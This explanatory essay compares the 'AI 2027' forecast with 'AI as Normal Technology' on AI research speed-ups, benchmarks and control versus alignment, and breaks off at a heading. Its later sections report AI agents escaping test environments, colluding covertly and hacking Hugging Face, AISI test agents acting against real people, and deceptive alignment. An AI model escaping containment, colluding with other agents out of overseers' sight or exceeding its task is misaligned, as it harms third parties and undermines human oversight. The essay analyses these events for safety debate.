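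If the multiplier stayed at 5, those 118 years of work would take almost 24 years, which would fit the slow change Narayanan and Kapoor expect quite well. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI will improve is therefore about how far the multiplier rises once AI has taken over the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

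In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argued against the high multipliers on the grounds that a complex process moves at the speed of its slowest step. In a related discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant pointed out that if AI gives no real help with just 1 percent of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. But a commenter on Newman's article replied that a superhuman AI researcher is better than people at every part of the job, so no part would be left for people to do. Newman conceded in *Updates from Comments* that he had misunderstood the term "superhuman AI researcher". He still found the very high multipliers hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

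The reply is correct, but only because of how Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher. Newman's doubt then applies to whether anyone will soon build a system with no weak spot. The commenter also granted that computing power could be a serious limit. A cleverer researcher would still need chips to run experiments and would not make those chips run faster.

But a cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments. *When Decades Become Days*, a discussion of the scenario, arrives at a 2,500-fold speed-up by multiplying several gains, including choosing experiments ten times better and learning five times more from each. These gains are guesses, and halving just those two would cut the speed-up to 625-fold.

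Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks appear only after others have gone. Their example is energy for data centres, whose importance became clear only when companies began investing hundreds of billions of dollars. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* raises a similar worry about economic growth. It draws on work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

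### Can a company build strong AGI in the laboratory?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will get strong AGI just by making language models bigger. They expect it to require slow feedback from the real world. Their original essay compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and similar games in hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Most organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so AI may need a separate loop in each industry, or even in each company.

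Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. He thinks AI takes longer because it learns less from each example, and he sees no reason why future systems couldn't learn more. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day, so even a modest improvement would let it learn a great deal from them.

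The comparison with teenagers is good evidence that a machine could learn to drive quickly, but weaker evidence that it would soon be allowed on the road. A regulator may still want millions of miles of safe driving before approving it, however few miles it needed to learn. That obstacle matters much less for AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only money and computer time. Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that there may be no single method that makes AI learn efficiently at everything. Language models can already pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but only for a limited set of tasks.

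### Would outside limits stop self-improvement?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think superintelligence would follow even if AI learned to improve itself. Many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so they would remain after it had improved its own design. In the keynote, Narayanan gave the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Other limits are mathematical. However intelligent an AI became, it could not predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too large.

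Narayanan also complained that people use "self-improvement", "AGI" and "superintelligence" as if each led automatically to the next. He distinguished between AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of these implies any of the others. Even self-improvement could mean either a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, or AI that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

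Alexander accepts that there are limits but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. The fastest person can run at about 25 miles per hour, but other things can go faster. He also argues that *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, not by hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use AI.

The need for clinical trials is a strong argument against curing most diseases by 2030. But AI research doesn't require testing models on patients, so clinical trials are only a weak argument against an AI company's models becoming far better at that research in 2027. To argue against that, Narayanan and Kapoor need to identify a bottleneck in the research itself.

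Narayanan's main candidate for a limit on self-improvement is creativity. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at tasks that call for judgement, and nobody has a clear test for a good idea. Self-improvement might therefore make AI faster and cheaper without making it more creative. The proofs AI produced in 2026 do not refute this, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking.

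Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered nearly the same obstacle. They gave a 30 percent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, possibly because research is harder to evaluate than code. They guessed that solving it would then take people 2 to 15 years without AI's help. They also gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. Narayanan thinks AI still has a very long way to go, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the obstacle to take years rather than decades, even without AI's help.

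### How much does a high test score show?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI benchmarks mostly lack it. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but that showed little about whether it could practise law. The exam rewards recalling and applying facts, which language models are very good at, and most legal work is harder to grade. They suspect that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work professionals do.

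The AI 2027 authors agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but they think it is smaller, especially for METR's RE-Bench and HCAST. HCAST is a set of mostly software tasks that METR also timed people on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider both benchmarks important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. That is reasonable, since the tasks resemble some of the work at AI companies more closely than a bar exam resembles a lawyer's work. But benchmark tasks need instructions and a way to score the answer, so they don't test the ability to decide what to work on, which is much of a researcher's job.

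The AI 2027 team has become more critical of the evidence from timed tasks. Its model used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete in about half of its attempts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the time horizon would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough. The team now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in April 2025 that testing AI with working professionals was the only sure way to find out how useful it is, so the two groups now disagree less about methods.

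Success half the time is also a low standard for an employee. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. If the AI had to succeed nine times out of ten, the forecast fell to tasks that would take a person hours or days.

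In his keynote, Narayanan explained why an average score can mislead. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, and a company could give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which would make it close to useless for work that nobody checks. His team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguishes between these cases. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically on the two benchmarks the team used, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

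### They disagree about what they disagree about

A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. Alexander thinks self-improvement is the main one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that it was not a crux for them, and that his cruxes were quite different from theirs. They think the argument is mainly about how new abilities lead to changes in society. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing rapidly, so they wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

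The two groups disagree even about how widely people use AI now. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like typing up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Both figures could be accurate, since "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment.

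The two groups also differ over forecasting. The AI 2027 authors keep asking what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other group's worldview, because people's choices could lead to radically different futures. Kokotajlo's own record supports their point. His 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 got the technology impressively right and its social effects largely wrong, as he has acknowledged. But a view without dates is also much harder to prove wrong.

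### From a sideshow to a research programme

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave self-improvement only a short passage. They thought it more likely that AI's share of AI research would grow gradually than that there would be a single moment of take-off. In any case, they wrote, their argument held "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". (Alexander agreed that progress would be gradual, in the way that the face of Mount Everest is gradual.)

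In September they explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". That makes RSI at least partly a crux for them, even if they don't call it one.

By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", giving recursive self-improvement as his example. That is weaker than the April 2025 claim, which was meant to hold however fast AI methods improved. He argued that this exception was unlikely to matter much. Companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, he said, but no milestone there would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the obstacles to using AI across the economy would still take decades to clear.

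On 10 November 2026, the two announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list how to measure progress towards self-improvement as the first of STABL's four research directions. They write that they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

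STABL's worldview is otherwise close to the original essay's. Its founders expect AI to transform society, at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They think existing institutions keep society stable but also need serious reform. They favour many defences against AI's risks, with resilience at the centre and alignment as only one part.

Kapoor and colleagues place other people on a chart with two axes, which measure how seriously someone takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives score high only on potential, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation. People who want to keep professions and institutions as they are score high only on obstacles. STABL aims to score high on both.

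Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change partly because of obstacles such as clinical trials, which can hold up new medicines. Their new organisation, STABL, is looking for ways to remove such obstacles. Its founders want to ask, for example, whether testing could become faster by doing more of it on computers. This is consistent with their forecast, but the more they succeed, the faster AI's effects will arrive.

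### Is there really no middle ground?

In a September 2025 newsletter post, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that combining the two texts might produce contradictions. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about everything.

Someone who expects strong AGI in 2028 can't justify predicting that it will take 40 years to change how companies work just by pointing out that electricity took that long. Much of that delay came from people having to learn how to use electric power and redesign factories around it, and strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as top people at learning and redesigning. Laws, strikes or a shortage of machines could still cause a long delay.

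Many other combinations are consistent. If AI sped up research tenfold and then stayed at that level, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years of work would take about 12. *Lossy self-improvement* describes another intermediate position, in which AI coding assistants bring a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, but language models will not necessarily keep accelerating progress on their own after that.

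Judging by their own writing, Narayanan and Kapoor are also unlikely to be wrong about everything at once. In the same newsletter post, they explain that their arguments about the economy and safety barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. For example, they could be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly but wrong that people can easily keep control of it.

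The most natural middle position is that AI will advance very fast inside AI companies but change the rest of the economy slowly. Both groups already accept some version of this. In *AI 2027*, the economy looks almost unchanged while AI takes over research, and the factories and robots follow about a year later. In his keynote, Narayanan said that self-improvement may come in the laboratory while the economy takes a couple of decades to catch up. Someone could consistently expect a delay between these two, such as seven years.

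## What could show which future is arriving?

At the end of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the signatories said they wanted metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures was coming. They said they were already working on some together and told readers to "stay tuned". Thirteen months later, they do not seem to have published any.

Each group has relied on its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor helped test whether AI agents can carry out a research project from start to finish, and the agents failed. The AI 2027 team pointed to an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both results could well be right, and each group can easily fit the other's into its own view.

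### AI agents attempt two research papers

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), whose members give an AI agent one long, messy real-world task and then study closely what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe the first test in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention from a person, and at one point it lost track of where some credentials were.

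Companies run demonstrations like this too, but outsiders often can't check them. In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code.

The research test was much harder than publishing an app. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN,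 a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. The alarm should go off when new data make the predictions worse, but not when the data change harmlessly.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for renting processors, its own computer, web access, and five days, which the team later extended to six. It could delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

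Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They could have sent the agents' papers to a conference anonymously, but conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that got in.

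Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, a "strong reject". The reviewers did like that the agents surveyed the literature well, ran hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble, and started from ideas that resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

The trouble began when those ideas did not work immediately. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours, after small experiments on mostly artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that this kind of alarm could not beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

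The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft from either of them, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them unread for that alone.

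Twelve collaborators who study AI agents for a living had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would get at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were not very surprising. But they had underestimated the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, and the agents fixed all but one by themselves.

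Earlier experiments found a similar gap between having an idea and carrying it out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey of research agents, reports that reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, but that this advantage disappeared when experts did the research.

### How far to trust the rejections

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure.

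Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. The agent failed in much the same way, although it found a real data set to work with. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The team argues that more resources would not have changed the main results, because the Claude agents left so much unspent. That is a good argument about the Claude agents, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which ran out of money.

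The age of the models matters more. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The rejections are evidence about the models outsiders could use in mid-2026, and Anthropic's own researchers probably had better ones.

Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they want "adversarial collaborators" in future tests. The AI 2027 authors would be the obvious choice, but none of them is among the research test's 24 authors. Participants from outside the Princeton group included Helen Toner of CSET and Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who had earlier criticised the large multipliers in *AI 2027*.

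### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic?

The AI 2027 authors rely most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment for this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

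The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but added that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

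METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Lifland and colleagues combined the doubling with the 80 percent and got a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That is about 80 percent of a doubling if speed-ups are multiplied rather than added (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

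The benchmark analysis could easily be off. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If 1.4 is right and AI still caused 80 percent of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3.

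METR also compared one company with its own past, and a company's past differs from its present in many ways besides AI. METR drew on more evidence than the index does, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check why METR ruled out computing power or where the 80 percent comes from. METR's staff saw that evidence and were still very uncertain, so the doubling is much better supported than the share of it due to AI.

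Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to calculate that this would speed up each researcher by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and the new code is as good as the old.

This is a different quantity from the 1.7. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted parts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) argues that a company can double its progress only if its researchers become far more than twice as productive. Better AI comes partly from more computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up, and partly from better methods, which would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better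 methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times.

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is a speed-up of about ten times. She compares this to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Their similar figure offers only limited support for hers, because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because such answers are hard to calibrate.

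When METR tried to time software developers with and without AI in a controlled trial, more and more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR (2026) thought this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low.

### The same evidence, read twice

Earlier in the year, the speed-up of AI research had looked like a weak point of *AI 2027*. An article on the blog Second Thoughts argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, and that by the forecasters' own estimate it had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted. A commenter replied that nobody could observe the speed-up directly, so the estimate was more of an educated guess. By November the estimate supported *AI 2027*, but it was still partly a guess.

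Narayanan and Kapoor can accept METR's doubling without changing their minds about open-ended research, because the index consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, where they already expected fast progress. They say, for example, that agents can quickly improve the efficiency of AI systems because it is easy to measure. When Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL in November, they described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's doubling and the rejected papers are consistent with such a gap.

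The AI 2027 authors can accept the rejected papers just as easily. An agent that does all the engineering and leaves the judgement to people could speed up a company enormously. It is also unclear how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research at all, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. And the agents' AI reviewers caught many of the mistakes, so a company might be able to train agents on that kind of criticism until they stop making them. (Since both papers were bad, though, nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.)

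Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work AI can do shows the disagreement most clearly. Lifland and colleagues extended its trends and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan looked at what seems to be the same chart and concluded that an intelligence explosion is nowhere near, noting that the highest level of automation was still at zero percent. His main argument was that many steps separate handing tasks to AI from faster progress, and many more separate faster progress from an explosion. He wrote that AI already writes almost all the code at many companies, but they still need their programmers. It is also unclear whether the software's users are better off.

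He even set aside the weaknesses his own team had found, because developers might soon overcome them. He expects people will still have to do the parts of a job that nobody can write down as a task. He also thinks science can slow down while each scientist produces more, especially if they all get their ideas from similar AI models. So a better score on his own test is unlikely to change his position.

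Someone who accepts METR's estimate can still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will do all of AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. He changed his view strongly on the first and moderately on the second. The second depends on whether AI's improvements to itself get faster even when computing power is fixed.

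The two bodies of evidence conflict on one point, "research taste", which is roughly how well a researcher chooses what to try. The AI 2027 authors include it in their model. When they kept only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, AI in the typical one already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested a few months earlier had nothing like it.

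Anthropic's internal models may be much better than Opus 4.8. They may also have good taste on problems with a score to improve and poor taste elsewhere. Or the speed-up may come from stronger help with coding, which Davidson mentions as one possible cause. In that case, the simulated futures overstate AI's judgement, and a superhuman researcher could be further away than one would infer from the 1.7, because AI would still have to acquire that judgement.

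### What would change their minds?

A commenter on Asterisk asked the signatories what evidence would most change each side's mind. Their later work partly answers the question, but few of the observations it describes come with a number that would settle the disagreement.

- *Agents start to pass shadow evaluations.* Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat them regularly with newer models, and want to know how quickly the agents' weaknesses in judgement and creativity disappear. If those weaknesses are gone within a year, one of their reasons for doubting fast self-improvement goes too. Narayanan would still have his others.
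- *Checkable tasks turn out to be enough.* Kapoor and Narayanan do not think companies can reach broad self-improvement by having agents push up measurable scores, but they say they will watch closely. Large gains on open-ended work from that kind of training would count against them.
- *Programmers at AI companies speed up faster or slower than expected.* To forecast when AI can replace those programmers, Lifland and colleagues take the gain above normal speed (0.5 for someone who works 1.5 times as fast), estimate how long it takes to double, and extend the trend. A longer doubling time would push their dates back. They also use the companies' revenue.
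- *Anthropic's index keeps accelerating, or stops.* If AI's help compounds, the score should soon rise by clearly more than 29 points a year. A steady 29 would be evidence against an explosion, but not immediately against the AI 2027 authors' dates, since one of their simple forecasts gets a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 without any further acceleration.
- *AI companies still want their human researchers in January 2028.* That would contradict what all the authors of the November update called likely, unless somebody had deliberately slowed development.
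- *An AI system builds its own successor without people.* Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong.

The last observation would probably persuade Narayanan and Kapoor most, but it would come very late for anyone hoping to prepare. A shadow evaluation could come much sooner. The team is trying to get access to Anthropic's stronger models, and the main runs cost at most $3,000 each in model use, plus the cost of processors. If a model with the taste of a median researcher is tested, the AI 2027 authors would need to explain another "strong reject", and Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain an acceptance. The two groups could agree in advance on the questions, the reviewers and the passing score, which would give them the joint metric they promised.

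## Why do both say not to rely on alignment or hand AI critical systems?

It may be years before any metric shows which group is right, but companies are already deciding how much to let AI do on its own. Three of the eleven points both groups agree on are relevant to that decision: alignment is unsolved (point 6), AI must not control critical systems (point 7), and the diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good (point 10). The groups agree on these points for different reasons, so their advice will differ if AI becomes much more capable.

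### Treat every system as possibly misaligned

In the joint statement in Asterisk, all five signatories expect AI systems to stay misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations miss. They therefore want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, however well it did on its tests, and to give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turned out to be misaligned.

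They also want investment in alignment research, and give four examples. Chain-of-thought monitorability concerns whether people can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Mechanistic interpretability means looking inside a model to work out how it produces its behaviour. Scalable oversight means finding ways to supervise work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. The science of generalisation studies how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. At least the first three would also help people supervise a model whose alignment training had failed, so someone who expects little from alignment can still want to fund them.

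In point 7, the signatories say they would not give current AI systems autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, tech companies or government decision-making. The heading is broader than the text because it also rules out "important decisions". Read literally, it would bar a bank from letting AI approve a mortgage, which the text would allow.

The mention of nuclear weapons is new for Narayanan and Kapoor, who left military AI out of their original essay because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

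### Control without alignment

In "AI as Normal Technology," published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people might lose control of AI: AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and then people can no longer control it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of keeping capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful AI will behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the process at the first step, because a system can do little damage, however capable it is, if it cannot reach anything important.

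"AI as Normal Technology" doubts that alignment can prevent misuse, partly because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email could be used for advertising or for fraud. More information about the user could help, but the model would then need access to personal data that an attacker might steal.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's alternatives come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system can access only the data and tools its task requires. Auditors test the system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors watch it while it runs. A circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a limited role for having a person approve every action, because the person usually ends up agreeing without scrutiny,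 or a competitor with a less safe process wins the business.

"AI as Normal Technology" also calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It supports controls for more ordinary reasons, such as accidents and misuse. Alexander objects that someone who is very uncertain about a danger should not act as though they were certain of safety.

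In September 2025, two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that control without alignment was possible and did not "even seem particularly hard".

### Passwords and spies

Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, agrees that control matters while AI is close to human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system even helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But he expects such systems to fail against superintelligence, and explains why with a joke about computer security by the computer scientist James Mickens. Mickens says that a good password and some care with strange emails will probably protect you from any enemy other than Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, but that nothing will protect you from Mossad.

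Alexander argues that ordinary cybersecurity works because it can rely on some simplifying assumptions. You know who is on your side, including software such as your spam filter. Your enemies won't spend a government's resources on you in particular. Hackers may evade arrest for a while, but they can't overturn the legal system that protects you. None of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Intelligence agencies face enemies more like that, and they worry that some of their own staff are spies, however good their computer security is. Alexander compares alignment to making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you, which he thinks is better than relying on a secure website.

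This is a good argument that loyalty matters. But intelligence agencies also restrict what each officer can see, because they know their vetting sometimes fails. That is a form of least privilege, so their example supports using both defences, as point 6 recommends. Alexander also needs to show that restrictions would fail against an AI insider, which depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If they are right, the defenders will be roughly as capable as the AI they are trying to control.

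Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people would give an AI power only step by step, as it proved reliable. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down, and nobody would ever put it in charge of anything important.

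That is convincing for a robot that makes its mistakes openly. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well during testing and stops once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important engineering problem, but no more than that. Developers can examine the inside of their own system, and they can use AI to help detect deception. (The first of these depends on interpretability, one of the areas that all five want to fund.)

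Alexander also doubts that companies will be so patient. He thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Grok lost almost no responsibility after this very public failure. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that answering questions on a social network is hardly a critical job.

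### When test systems reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, AI agents gained access that nobody meant to give them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

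Ajeya Cotra, who later made the estimate of AI's effect on research speed, was one of its independent investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately.

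Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told the magazine that companies had been running such tests for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

These incidents are a problem for the argument that AI must earn its power, because that argument assumes that people decide how much power AI gets. The agents took some for themselves during testing that was supposed to show whether they could be trusted with it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A year after writing that control did not seem particularly hard, they say it is not a solved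 problem. They are cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with AI, provided that companies and governments invest enough in researching better methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing how companies work so that people use them.

They still think that an extra dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, because existing methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, took a similar approach after an incident of its own. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed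 how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its testing, and none of these changes required a better-aligned model. The tighter internet limits probably made the tests less realistic, though, because AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

The AI 2027 authors can point to OpenAI's change of mind about the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue but has since concluded that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In July, Alexander had already called it a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators had not intended, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Better security would have stopped these agents without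 changing what they were trying to do, and if the AI 2027 authors are right, future models will be much better at doing it.

Both readings are correct, since the attack required failures of both alignment and control, and preventing either would have stopped it. The incidents therefore support point 6, which recommends working on both, but they give little reason to prefer one group's version of it. They also don't show which failure will be easier to prevent in far more capable models.

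The two sides also disagree about how much warning to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the agents were bad at hiding their traces, and that the public found out while such agents were still far from causing serious harm. That is what they would expect if AI becomes dangerous gradually. Cotra calls the same attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Monitoring gets harder

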